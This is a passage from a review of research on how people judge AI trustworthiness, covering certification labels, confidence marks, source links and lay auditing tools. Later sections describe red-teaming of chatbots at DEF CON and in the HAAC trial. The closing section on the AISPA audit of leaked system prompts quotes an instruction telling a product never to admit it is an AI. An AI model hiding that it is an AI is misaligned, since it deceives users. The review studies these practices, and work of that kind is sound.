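OwnYourAI also reports that people followed correct advice more often when the system was certified, especially when the system was unreliable. It presents this as more appropriate reliance, but the same thing would happen if the label made people follow all advice more often, right or wrong. To demonstrate better judgement, the study would also need to show that people did not accept more wrong advice, and the summary gives no figures for that.

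Another concern comes from research that Tausch and colleagues review, which suggests that labels raise trust only in systems below a certain level of trustworthiness. If so, giving the same label to a mediocre system and an excellent one would make people's trust in the two more alike.

If a certifier is strict, a label that raises trust in the systems it covers makes people's trust more accurate, so it's useful to know that people respond to labels. Participants in Study 3 read that a panel of experts had checked the system, so trusting it more was reasonable. For labels to work this way in a real market, though, people would have to respond more to a strict certifier's label than to a lax one's. Otherwise a lax certifier could win the same trust at lower cost.

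The evidence that people can tell strict certifiers from lenient ones is weak. Wischnewski and colleagues found that people's trust in the issuer mattered, but an issuer can be well known without being strict. Participants in the same study wanted verification of the AI system more than any other kind of certification, yet they understood verification seals the least. In Study 2 of de Almeida and colleagues, listing the seven requirements on the label raised cognitive trust by a further 0.55 points on a seven-point scale. The list showed what the certifier had examined but not how thoroughly, and any certifier can print one. No one can tell whether the increase in trust was the right size, because points on the scale don't translate into a probability that the system is good.

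A better test would let people choose between good and bad systems and count how often they chose well. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, using quality scores instead of labels. Participants worked on three tasks, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and could hand each decision to one of ten AI systems. The researchers varied how many of the systems were poor. Without information about quality, people used AI too little when few systems were poor and too much when many were.

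Showing each system's accuracy helped people avoid the poor ones, even though the score left out a second measure, data quality. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems, though it was smaller when most systems were poor. People handed decisions to better systems without handing over more decisions overall. An experiment that measured only people's willingness to use AI, as most label studies do, would have missed this benefit.

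Even when participants could see both measures, they delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and did around 20% worse than if they had delegated everything. The experiment's scores were accurate by design, whereas a real buyer has to trust the certifier's scores.

Labels could also help without improving anyone's judgement, by giving companies a reason to improve their products. Erlei and colleagues point to restaurants, where prominent hygiene grades led to better practices and drew customers to higher-graded places. They also mention public report cards for healthcare providers, which influenced patients' choices but led some providers to choose their patients selectively. AI developers could similarly improve their products, or improve only what the certifier measures.

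### What to show and who should certify

In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues interviewed 16 people, mostly software developers and other technical staff, about prototype labels modelled on EU energy labels. Each label gave an image-recognition model an overall grade and showed its accuracy, energy use and speed, and how well it handled corrupted images.

Interviewees liked being able to compare models at a glance, but several couldn't work out what the grade meant. The grade combined all four measures, so a model with an accuracy of 63% got an A, while a slower model that used much more energy got a C despite an accuracy of 81%. A buyer who took the A to mean "most accurate" would have chosen the model that made almost twice as many mistakes. Some interviewees also misread the individual measures. One thought robustness meant that the model rarely "hallucinates",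 or makes things up, which is a problem for chatbots but not for these models.

More detail would help experts but put off everyone else, and interviewees disagreed about whom the labels were for. Several suggested letting users adjust the weight of each measure, or adding a second page with explanations. With adjustable weights, a buyer who cares mostly about accuracy could get a grade that reflects this, but a seller could also pick weights that hide a weakness, a danger Fischer and colleagues acknowledge.

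The measures on the label also influenced what people cared about. Hardly anyone mentioned energy use when describing what they needed from AI, but many discussed it as important after seeing it on the label. Similarly, a school might overlook safety for children if the label left it out.

Interviewees disagreed about who should grant labels. Many wanted a central, official or independent authority but struggled to name one. Nearly half worried about bias, including that someone might bribe the authority or that companies might game the label, which one interviewee said had happened with organic food. Others preferred an open method that let companies certify themselves and outsiders repeat the tests. Such self-certification is credible only if someone repeats the tests, which a parent or teacher is unlikely to do.

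The sample limits what these interviews show about the public, because only one interviewee had no practical experience with AI and five were former colleagues of the researchers. Two of the researchers had also developed the labelling software. OwnYourAI summarises another set of interviews, in which experts and lay people agreed that high-risk AI systems need mandatory certification, testing in real-world conditions and frequent re-checks. The experts added that certifiers of medical AI should test how well doctors perform when using the system, rather than test the system alone.

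### Labels in use

No AI trust label has official international acceptance, according to de Almeida and colleagues. They also say the OECD has begun developing one, but they cite only an entry in the OECD's unvetted catalogue of tools.

Most existing marks certify something narrower than a system's overall trustworthiness. The Swiss Digital Initiative, a foundation, grants a Digital Trust Label to digital services that meet its criteria on matters such as security and data protection. Pfeuffer adapted these criteria for her 2025 labels. Companies can also hire an outside auditor to certify them against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The auditor checks the company's processes, so the certificate does not show how often any particular product is wrong.

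The EU's AI Act provides for a CE mark, already found on toys and electrical goods, on high-risk AI systems, including hiring software like the fictional MyJob. Providers assess most of these systems themselves, so a job applicant who sees the mark is usually relying on the provider's own word. None of these schemes publishes how many bad systems pass, which a buyer would need to know for the calculation above.

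## Experiments on confidence marks and sources in chatbots

A certification label covers a whole product, but even a chatbot that is usually right gets some answers wrong, so designers attach marks to individual answers. These can be a percentage ("85% confident"), a label ("high confidence"), hedged wording ("I'm not sure, but"), highlighting on doubtful words, or links to sources that the user can check. All except the links depend on an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right.

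### Where a confidence figure comes from

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, describe three ways to estimate a language model's confidence in an answer. A model writes by giving every possible next word a probability, so a developer can look up the probabilities of the words it chose. The developer can also ask the model how confident it is, or ask it the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. None of these methods checks the answer against the facts. If a model has learned a common mistake, it may give the mistake a high probability, report high confidence in it and repeat it every time. Models also tend to overstate their confidence.

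A confidence figure can be right on average without helping a reader judge any particular answer. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and marks every answer "60%". The marks are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone pick out the wrong answers. To do that, the model's confidence has to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong. Researchers call this discrimination and measure it with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

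In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, AUC was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. They simulated a model with an AUC of 0.71 that gets 25% of questions wrong. The model could cut its error rate to 5% by withholding the answers it was least confident about, but it would also withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUC of 0.85, it would still withhold about 28% of its right answers. Some of the reviewed studies used models as old as GPT-4, and none of the figures covers chatbots that look things up, so current products may do better.

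Yona and colleagues would rather have a chatbot hedge its doubtful answers than withhold them. Hedging works only if users notice the hedge and act on it sensibly.

### What the figures contain and users miss

Without confidence marks, people are poor at judging whether a chatbot's answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. Participants read each answer with the model's explanation and estimated the chance that it was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which participants did not see.

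Steyvers and colleagues found that the models' internal confidence separated correct from incorrect answers better (AUC 0.75 to 0.78) than people's estimates did (0.59 to 0.60), a difference they call the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap, meaning that people's confidence matched the models' accuracy less well than the models' own confidence did. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people believed the answers too readily.

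Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. The AUC for this was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with only a statement of the model's confidence, a difference that could easily be chance.

Other participants saw answers worded as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and they were more confident in the answers that sounded surer. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In the lens model's terms, the wording gave people a good cue that they could not see before. But the researchers selected these cases afterwards, so no participant used a chatbot whose wording always matched its internal confidence.

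In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered the questions themselves. Well-matched wording improved their estimates but not the accuracy of their answers. Most of them lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a right one. When they overruled the chatbot, they were right 33% of the time, while the chatbot was right on 39% of the same questions. A confidence mark is probably most useful to someone who can look the answer up or ask an expert.

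### What "85% confident" means to people

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest study of these marks, conducted in three parts between March and June 2025. The researchers first interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI weekly or daily. The interviewees looked at mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects, with marks such as "85%" and "30%".

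All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what the number meant. Suppose an answer contains ten statements and carries the mark "85% confident". The interviewees' readings would lead to quite different behaviour:

- The answer has an 85% chance of being right, so the user might check it if the matter is important.
- About 85% of the answer is accurate, so one or two of the ten statements are probably wrong and she should look for them.
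- About 85% of the answer comes from the source it cites, so everything depends on how good that source is.
- The chatbot has already checked its answer, so she needn't bother.

Several interviewees switched between interpretations during a single interview. Most preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact, though some objected that nobody had explained how the chatbot calculated them.

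Phrases that a designer might well treat as synonyms can differ in how much they lead people to rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 52% of the time when it began with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of the time when it began with "I'm pretty confident it's". For "I'm not sure, maybe it's", the figure was 4%.

Warren and colleagues then surveyed 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. Almost everyone (94.7%) said they checked answers sometimes but not always, while 14 said they always did and 39 said they never did. They mostly checked by searching online or looking at the chatbot's sources, and asking the chatbot about its confidence was among the least common methods. Even so, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health, compared with 59% for everyday questions such as recipes.

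About 95% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge a chatbot's accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that much of this confidence is misplaced, although their participants were different people judging older models.

### The experiment with 5,151 people

For the third part, 5,151 American chatbot users each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The answer was either right or wrong, and the wrong one on labetalol gave a starting dose five times too high. Depending on the group, the answer came with a confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage, icons for its sources, source icons plus confident or hesitant wording, or no mark at all.

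Participants rated the chatbot on five-point scales, learned whether its answer was right, and then rated it again. In the first ratings, the type of mark explained only 0.2% to 0.4% of the variation, after allowing for the other factors. Participants trusted the chatbot most when it showed confidence labels, followed by source icons. Both scored only about 0.15 standard deviations higher than percentages, the format most interviewees had preferred. People who saw a mark often gave ratings no different from those of people who saw none.

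Whether the mark showed high or low confidence made a little more difference. People rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 on average, and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. In the same analysis, right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so marking an answer as high rather than low confidence raised its rating about as much as being right did.

Warren and colleagues put high and low confidence marks on right and wrong answers alike, so following the marks could not have helped anyone. Their experiment found that people responded weakly to the marks, but it can't show whether marks that are usually right would make people's judgement more accurate.

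Once participants knew whether the answer was right, the type of mark no longer had a detectable effect on trust or on their overall impression. Trust then depended almost entirely on correctness, and was nearly two standard deviations higher for right answers than for wrong ones. This is only a weak criticism of the marks, because someone who already knows the answer doesn't need an estimate of whether it is right. In everyday use, people often never find out whether an answer was right, so they act on their first impression.

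Among people who saw a confidence mark, trust rose by 0.45 points when the answer turned out to be right and fell by 1.42 when it turned out to be wrong. Confident errors seemed to reduce trust the most, so Warren and colleagues suggest that designers err on the side of low confidence. The fall may have been larger partly because high-confidence marks had already raised trust, leaving it further to drop.

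People were more sceptical of the medical answers regardless of the confidence mark. Before they learned whether the answers were right, their trust in the medical ones was 0.25 standard deviations lower than in the gardening ones and 0.15 lower than in the physics ones. Caution about drug doses is sensible, but people doubted the right dose as well as the dangerous one, and they still trusted the medical chatbot less after learning that its answer was right. Only the medical answers ended by advising the reader to consult a healthcare professional, which may have added to the doubt. Warren and colleagues report that confidence marks seemed to have less effect on medical questions, the topic on which most people in their survey wanted them.

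### Hedged wording and highlighted words

Hedged wording can change what people do as well as how they rate a chatbot. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most had help from an AI search engine whose answers came from that year's Microsoft Copilot and were wrong half the time. They could also look things up.

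| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Wish to use it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| Half the answers began with "I'm not sure, but" or similar | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Half the answers began with "It's not clear, but" or similar | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% (same answer by chance) | 74.2% | not asked |

The first-person hedge made people less likely to agree with the system, more accurate in their answers and less keen to use it. The impersonal hedge had weaker effects, none of them statistically significant.

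The researchers added hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was wrong. The hedges improved accuracy by making people more cautious about a system that was wrong half the time, but those people still did no better than people without AI. With a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, random hedges would mostly cast doubt on correct answers.

Highlighting the doubtful parts of an answer should be more useful because it shows people where to look. Villavicencio and colleagues tested this with 192 people and eight medical questions, half of which the chatbot answered wrongly. One group saw a single uncertainty bar for the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a number for each step of the argument, a third saw uncertain words shaded red, and a fourth saw no marks.

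Accuracy did not differ significantly among the four groups, which got between 62% and 66% of questions right. People who saw shaded words agreed with the chatbot more often than people who saw no marks (73.0% against 67.4%), although a warning should have the opposite effect. People who saw the diagram clicked on a link for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for those who saw no marks, and they also searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues think the diagram was clear enough that people felt they could judge the answer from it alone. If so, it led people to rely on the model's assessment of its own answer instead of checking outside evidence.

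The chatbot was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The researchers kept its confidence figures, which were often too high, because real products have the same fault. They calculated the shading from word probabilities and the other two marks from the model's stated confidence, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the shading's finer detail from the effect of using a different measure of confidence. A word can also have a low probability just because several synonyms would have fit equally well.

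### Source links

A link to a source gives the user evidence that doesn't depend on the model's estimate of its own accuracy. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested links with 308 people in August 2024, using answers they had prepared with the chatbots of the time. The questions were hard, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, and half the answers were wrong.

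| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more with answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, so they improved judgement rather than just raising or lowering trust. The evidence for sources is more direct than for any other mark in these experiments, but the improvement was modest. When answers included an explanation, as chatbot answers nearly always do, adding sources reduced agreement with wrong answers from 82.8% to 76.9%.

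People were also less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when the explanation was consistent (83.3%). Only three of the twelve wrong explanations happened to contain contradictions, so this result depends on very few examples.

The main problem with links is that most people don't open them. Of the 308 participants, 189 clicked no sources in the four tasks that offered them, and only 45 clicked in all four. People who clicked a source beside a wrong answer reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Some of this difference may be because careful people click more. Most of those who clicked still gave the wrong answer, although the sources were real and mostly accurate.

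People also overstate how often they use sources. In the 2023 experiment on hedged wording, participants said they had used the linked sources on 64% to 72% of questions, depending on the group, but they had clicked on a link on only 31% to 35%. One participant explained that they took the AI's answer to be right if a link's title matched it. Survey answers about checking sources, including those in Warren and colleagues' survey, are probably exaggerated too.

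Links can affect people who don't open them. In the 2025 study, adding sources to a wrong answer that had no explanation raised participants' confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. Several of Warren and colleagues' interviewees took links as a sign that the chatbot had done its research, although some had followed links to websites that didn't exist. They wanted the chatbot to show the relevant passage from the source beside the claim, which would make checking quicker.

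### Designs that force reflection

If people won't check an AI's advice voluntarily, a designer can make it harder to accept the advice without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested such designs, which they call cognitive forcing functions, before chatbots were in wide use. One design made people wait for the AI's suggestion so that they would form their own view first. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI gave them advice that was right 75% of the time.

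When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, 64% of people who saw its suggestion with a simple explanation accepted it. Forcing designs reduced this to 48% and raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. But 49% of people working without AI found the right ingredient, so the forcing designs undid only part of the harm. For the whole decision, including the replacement, the fall in overreliance was not statistically significant. Averaged over all questions, the two kinds of design led to about equally good decisions.

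This study provides only weak evidence that people dislike designs that make them think, though other researchers often cite it for that claim. Participants did find the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). They also gave them slightly lower scores for trust and for wanting to use the system often, but neither difference was significant. People who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that chooses between designs by asking users which they prefer may well end up with the one whose users catch fewer errors.

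Requiring approval is a milder way to make people stop and think. *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) describes CoSLR, an AI system that helps researchers write systematic reviews of the literature on a question. It stops at three checkpoints until the user approves its work, which takes a single confirmation each time. After using it for about 15 minutes, 63 people, mostly researchers and students, rated its usability 3.78 out of 5 on average. When asked how far they trusted its summaries "without additional human checking", 22 of them answered 4 or 5, despite the mandatory checkpoints.

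This doesn't prove that those 22 people skipped any checks. Islam and colleagues point out that they measured an attitude, and that some participants may have taken the question to mean checks beyond the mandatory ones. They didn't measure how accurate the summaries were, so the trust may have been deserved. Participants also don't seem indifferent, since about 70% wanted more opportunities to step in.

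The study shows that a good usability score is not evidence of careful checking. Someone who approves a summary without reading it can find the screens just as pleasant as someone who reads every cited paper first. To tell these users apart, a developer would have to record what they opened before approving, or test them with planted errors. Islam and colleagues suggest keeping the more demanding checks, such as opening a cited source, for the stages where a mistake would do the most harm.

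### One sitting and months of use

Most of these experiments lasted between 6 and 24 minutes, which is long enough to find out how people interpret a mark that is new to them and, if the experiment includes a decision, whether the mark changes it. Warren and colleagues gave participants no decision to make and showed them a screenshot without clickable links.

These experiments are a weaker guide to everyday habits, partly because the chatbots in most of them were wrong about half the time. Participants in the 2025 study on sources spent about a minute longer on a question when they clicked on a source. If clicking caused the whole difference in accuracy between those who clicked and those who didn't, a user would have to check about 16 answers to correct one error. If only one answer in 20 is wrong, she would have to check about 156, which would take more than two and a half hours. As chatbots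 improve, people have less reason to open links, and the remaining errors become easier to miss.

Users might also learn over time how reliable a mark is. Someone who finds that answers marked "high confidence" are nearly always right could reasonably stop checking them. A single bad experience could have the opposite effect. A 17-year-old interviewed by Warren and colleagues said that after a confident wrong answer he would be "very mad" and would probably not use AI again. The participants whose trust fell by 1.42 points rated the chatbot moments after learning of its mistake, and the researchers did not ask them again a month later to see whether the drop had lasted.

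## Trials of tools for testing an AI system oneself

Confidence marks and source links help people check a chatbot's answers one at a time. Most people decide whether to use a chatbot at all by asking it a few questions and guessing from the answers how it would do on everything else. Some researchers have studied how people make this guess, and others have built tools that let lay people test a system more thoroughly than they could in an evening of chatting.

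### What people conclude from a few answers

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise from a language model's answer to one question to its performance on another. They showed people a question and asked how likely a model was to get it right. Participants then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks on subjects including mathematics, law and literature, and the researchers collected 18,972 responses.

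People mostly left their estimates unchanged when the researchers paired questions at random, but revised them when the two questions seemed related. Someone who sees a model answer a university physics question may expect it to answer elementary mathematics questions too, but learn nothing about how well it would answer questions on Japanese literature. This reasoning is sensible for judging people but can fail with AI systems, which may have gaps that no person with the same strengths would have.

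Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. One can do only arithmetic, while the other can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. Suppose a user tries both, then asks each model ten questions of every type she thinks it can answer. She trusts the first model only with arithmetic and gets ten right answers. She concludes that the second can do any mathematics, and gets 20 right answers and ten wrong ones. If a wrong answer harms her more than a right one helps her, she was better off with the weaker model.

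The real models in the study showed a similar pattern. Larger models matched people's expectations better when mistakes mattered little, but the largest did worse when mistakes were serious, because a short interaction left people overconfident about them. The models tested, including GPT-4, are long out of date. Current ones may have fewer strange gaps in ability, but people still tend to ask harder questions of a more impressive chatbot.

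Other studies suggest that people generalise too broadly. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI system's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people used the same AI system for several unrelated tasks. These were grammar, travel and questions about images, according to *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), which appears to reanalyse the same experiment. In each of ten rounds per task, participants saw the AI's answer, chose whether to use it, learned whether it was right, and rated how likely the AI was to be right in future. Their beliefs about its accuracy carried over from one task to the next, and they adjusted these beliefs too little after seeing it succeed or fail. Their decisions to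 use the AI closely followed these beliefs.

This seems to conflict with Vafa and colleagues' finding that most answers don't change people's expectations of a model. But participants in that study saw a single answer from an unnamed model, whereas the 240 people had time to form an impression of one system. Perhaps people form a general idea of how good an AI system is, hardly revise it after one more answer, and apply it to tasks where it no longer holds.

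People testing a chatbot at home can mark only the answers they are able to check, so they may learn little about the questions for which they most need help. Even if they choose their questions well, a dozen are too few to reveal an occasional fault. According to *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), earlier studies found that an error on an easy task lowered people's estimates of a system's accuracy more than an error on a hard one.

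### Users who test in public

Many people trying a system can find problems that one person would miss. In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic photo cropping tended to focus on white faces and on women. *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*, by Lam, Pan and colleagues, recounts that Twitter had apparently tested the software for racial and gender bias before release and found none. The following year, Twitter offered prizes to anyone who could demonstrate harmful bias in the same software, and some successful entrants had no expertise in machine learning. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) reports that user-organised audits have led large technology companies to change algorithms or stop using them.

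Companies and governments have since organised such testing on a larger scale. Meta adopted Dynabench, a research platform that invites users to look for errors and harmful behaviour in AI models, according to *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022). At the hacker convention DEF CON, more than 2,000 hackers, students and researchers tried to make chatbots from Meta, Google, OpenAI and others misbehave, a practice known as red-teaming. NIST and the US government later launched nationwide red-teaming events.

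A public event like this gives developers a list of faults to fix. A prospective user learns much less from it, because the participants were trying to cause failures. A chatbot that failed 500 times at such an event may be safer in ordinary use than one that failed 50 times, if more people, or more skilled people, attacked it.

### IndieLabel

Someone who thinks an algorithm treats her community unfairly may have a handful of examples and no way to tell whether they are typical. IndieLabel, the tool that Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) present in *End-User Audits*, helps her find out without labelling thousands of examples herself. Its test case was Perspective API, software that websites use to score how toxic a comment is, so that they can hide it or send it to a moderator. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) explains how an audit works:

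1. The user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". They cover the whole range, with extra examples close to the line between toxic and non-toxic.
2. In about 30 seconds, IndieLabel trains a small model that predicts how she would rate thousands of other comments. It draws on the individual ratings in Perspective's own training data, much as a film service recommends films by finding viewers with similar tastes.
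3. She chooses a topic, such as a group of related insults, and sees a chart of where Perspective's scores agree and disagree with her predicted ratings.
4. She reads the comments behind the disagreements, picks out the ones that make her case, and writes a report for the developer.

Seventeen people without technical training tried an audit of several topics, which takes about half an hour. They found problems that experts had already documented and some that experts had largely missed. For example, Perspective was too lenient towards veiled hate speech and too strict about slurs reclaimed by the groups they once targeted. People who belong to such a group, or know it well, are more likely to think of testing how a system handles reclaimed slurs.

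The comparison with earlier expert audits is good evidence that lay people using IndieLabel can find real problems, but it doesn't show how many they would have found without the tool. The method's second step is also a weak point. If the small model misjudges the user's opinions, the chart will show false disagreements and omit some real ones. The user can catch the false ones by reading the comments, but has no easy way to notice the missing ones.

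IndieLabel suits toxicity because people can reasonably disagree about what is toxic, so the user's own view is a fair standard. Some of the 17 participants objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when the writer meant it as an insult, while others wanted it removed everywhere. A developer has to choose between these views, and the audit at least makes the choice visible. Comparing the system with the user's opinion would be a poor test for a question with a correct answer, such as the dose of a drug.

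Lam, Pan and colleagues' public version of IndieLabel sends users' reports to a database of AI vulnerabilities. The method could also work for job-application software or social media feeds, but auditors need a suitable dataset. When the developer won't cooperate, a dataset is harder to find, and auditors have to rely on public pressure for changes.

### WeAudit

People use IndieLabel alone, whereas WeAudit, a later tool for auditing image generators, has lay auditors learn from each other. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) describe WeAudit as two connected loops, investigate and deliberate, made up of six activities: exploring, inspecting, reflecting, reporting, discussing and verifying.

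Suppose an auditor asks an image generator for pictures of a surgeon (exploring) and looks through the results (inspecting), which all show men. She considers whether this could harm anyone, and whom (reflecting), then writes it up (reporting). Other auditors comment (discussing) and check whether the finding holds up (verifying), and the exchange may give her an idea of what to try next. She can also see worked examples and what others have already explored, which should help her avoid repeating their work.

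In a field study lasting several weeks, WeAudit users found subtle failures that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. AI practitioners found the reports usable and were interested in adding them to their regular evaluations. Several weeks of use provide stronger evidence than a single laboratory session, but the study evaluated WeAudit as a whole, so it is unclear how much the discussions contributed compared with other features, such as the worked examples. The practitioners' interest also doesn't show that any product was corrected as a result.

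Who does the testing may matter as much as the tool. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a project that designed audit tools with teachers in Hawai'i, notes that companies often recruit lay auditors through paid piecework websites, which may not produce the best results. It also notes that few tools address the harms a particular community experiences. *MonitrLLM* (2026) collects community members' real conversations with language models, along with what they wanted and whether they felt they got it. This avoids artificial test questions, but a user who doesn't notice that an answer is wrong may record it as a success.

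### HAAC's trial with 71 auditors

Lay auditors often run out of ideas, and many find writing reports tedious. Park and colleagues added AI helpers to WeAudit's two loops to deal with both problems. They tried the resulting system, Human-Agent Audit Collaboration (HAAC), on a chatbot that recommends products to shoppers.

The auditor describes an imaginary shopper, a product and the kinds of failure she wants to look for. A Scenario Generator then proposes three messages that might expose such a failure, with a reason for each. She can send one, change it or write her own. She reads the chatbot's reply on her own and decides whether to continue. When she ends the conversation, a Detector flags possible failures and rates how serious they are, and a Report Generator drafts a report. She makes the final decision on both. A Synthesizer groups the finished reports for the people responsible for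 the chatbot.

The trial took place in February 2026 with 71 students from one course at an American university. Most had never done red-teaming. Each spent 12 minutes testing the chatbot with the three helpers and 12 minutes without them. About half started with the helpers, so practice should not explain the difference.

| | Without helpers | With helpers |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent by all auditors | 248 | 310 |
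| Average share of an auditor's messages that succeeded in exposing a failure | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Different strategies tried per auditor | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Types of failure covered per auditor | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Messages whose result the auditor rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

The success rate more than tripled overall, but it rose for only 30 of the 71 auditors. It fell for six, and the other 35 exposed no failures in either condition. Auditors sent an average of only about four messages per session, so any one auditor was likely to find nothing, even though the class as a whole exposed 62 failures. A parent or buyer who spent the same 24 minutes with the chatbot could easily have concluded that it was safe.

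Part of the increase may come from how auditors judged the replies. A message counted as successful if its sender said so, and no independent expert checked. Messages that auditors wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time in the session with helpers, compared with 4.4% in the session without. The AI's suggestions can't have improved these messages directly, but auditors may have learned from the suggestions, as several said they had. They may also have noticed more failures because the Detector pointed them out, or counted some harmless replies as failures. The AI-written messages succeeded 19.1% of the time, not significantly more often than the self-written ones in the same session. Park and colleagues suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing which condition they came from, which would separate better testing from more generous scoring.

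There are good reasons to worry about the scoring. The Detector flagged a failure in 275 of 310 cases, and several students complained that it flagged harmless replies. In 264 of the 275, auditors recorded the same type of failure as the Detector. Auditors had an AI draft available for 160 reports and submitted 150 of those drafts unchanged. One student admitted not having "spent much time actually thinking" when working with the AI, and felt more connected to the reports written alone.

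However, the match on failure types is weaker evidence than it seems that auditors accepted the Detector's labels uncritically. Auditors counted only 51 messages as successful in the session with helpers, so in at least 224 cases the Detector flagged a failure and the auditor did not record a success. Some auditors probably disagreed with the Detector and didn't bother to correct its label, while others may have reserved "success" for the particular failure they were looking for. The unedited drafts are clearer evidence that people let the AI do the work. They also make the records hard to interpret, because a developer reading one can't tell whether a person thought about it.

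### What practitioners need before they act

For their second study, Park and colleagues gave the students' reports to four people who evaluate AI systems in online retail. In interviews of about an hour, these practitioners tried the audit tool, explored a dashboard of the combined results, and said what they would need before acting on a finding.

The practitioners first wanted to know what the auditors had tested. The dashboard also lists attempts that did not make the system fail, because the significance of ten failures depends on whether there were 20 attempts or 2,000. One practitioner wanted it to show success rates for each category without extra clicks. Another asked who had taken part and what the broad label "safety" covered.

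They also differed in what they would look at first. One started with the most frequent type of failure and asked whether the model was at fault or a separate filter was missing. Another would report any problem with privacy or fairness, however rare. A third put severity ahead of frequency. A single ranking of findings would have suited only some of them.

Several practitioners wanted to be able to repeat a test, so that after fixing a fault they could replay the conversation that exposed it and check whether the fault was gone. A saved conversation could then become a permanent test, like the community-written tests on the platform Weval. For a fair comparison, the record has to include the version of the chatbot and of every AI helper. If the Detector has changed between tests, a fall in the number of failures may not mean the chatbot has improved.

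The practitioners had the same doubts about the helpers. They asked when someone had last updated the Scenario Generator's strategies and whether its suggestions were becoming repetitive. One said their job was now "to manage the red teaming agents" rather than to do the red-teaming. Four people from one industry can't represent everyone who receives audit reports, but their questions about coverage and repeatability apply to lay audits of almost any product.

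### Reading a product's hidden instructions

All these tools test a system from the outside, but people can also judge a chatbot by reading its developer's instructions. Most AI products start each conversation with such instructions, called a system prompt, which the user normally can't see. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) audited the system prompts of 88 commercial products, which they took from public collections of leaked or openly published prompts.

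The method labels instructions as protective or problematic under eight headings: honesty about being an AI, truthfulness, privacy, safe use of tools, respect for the user's choices, handling of unsafe requests, prevention of harm, and fairness. For example, "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant" is problematic under the first heading. The method does not label instructions that only define what the product does.

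In the audit, a language model first proposed labels for every relevant sentence. Six trained people then checked its proposals and added what it had missed, and three experts reviewed the remaining labels. An instruction counted as problematic only if all three experts agreed, because a false accusation could damage a company's reputation.

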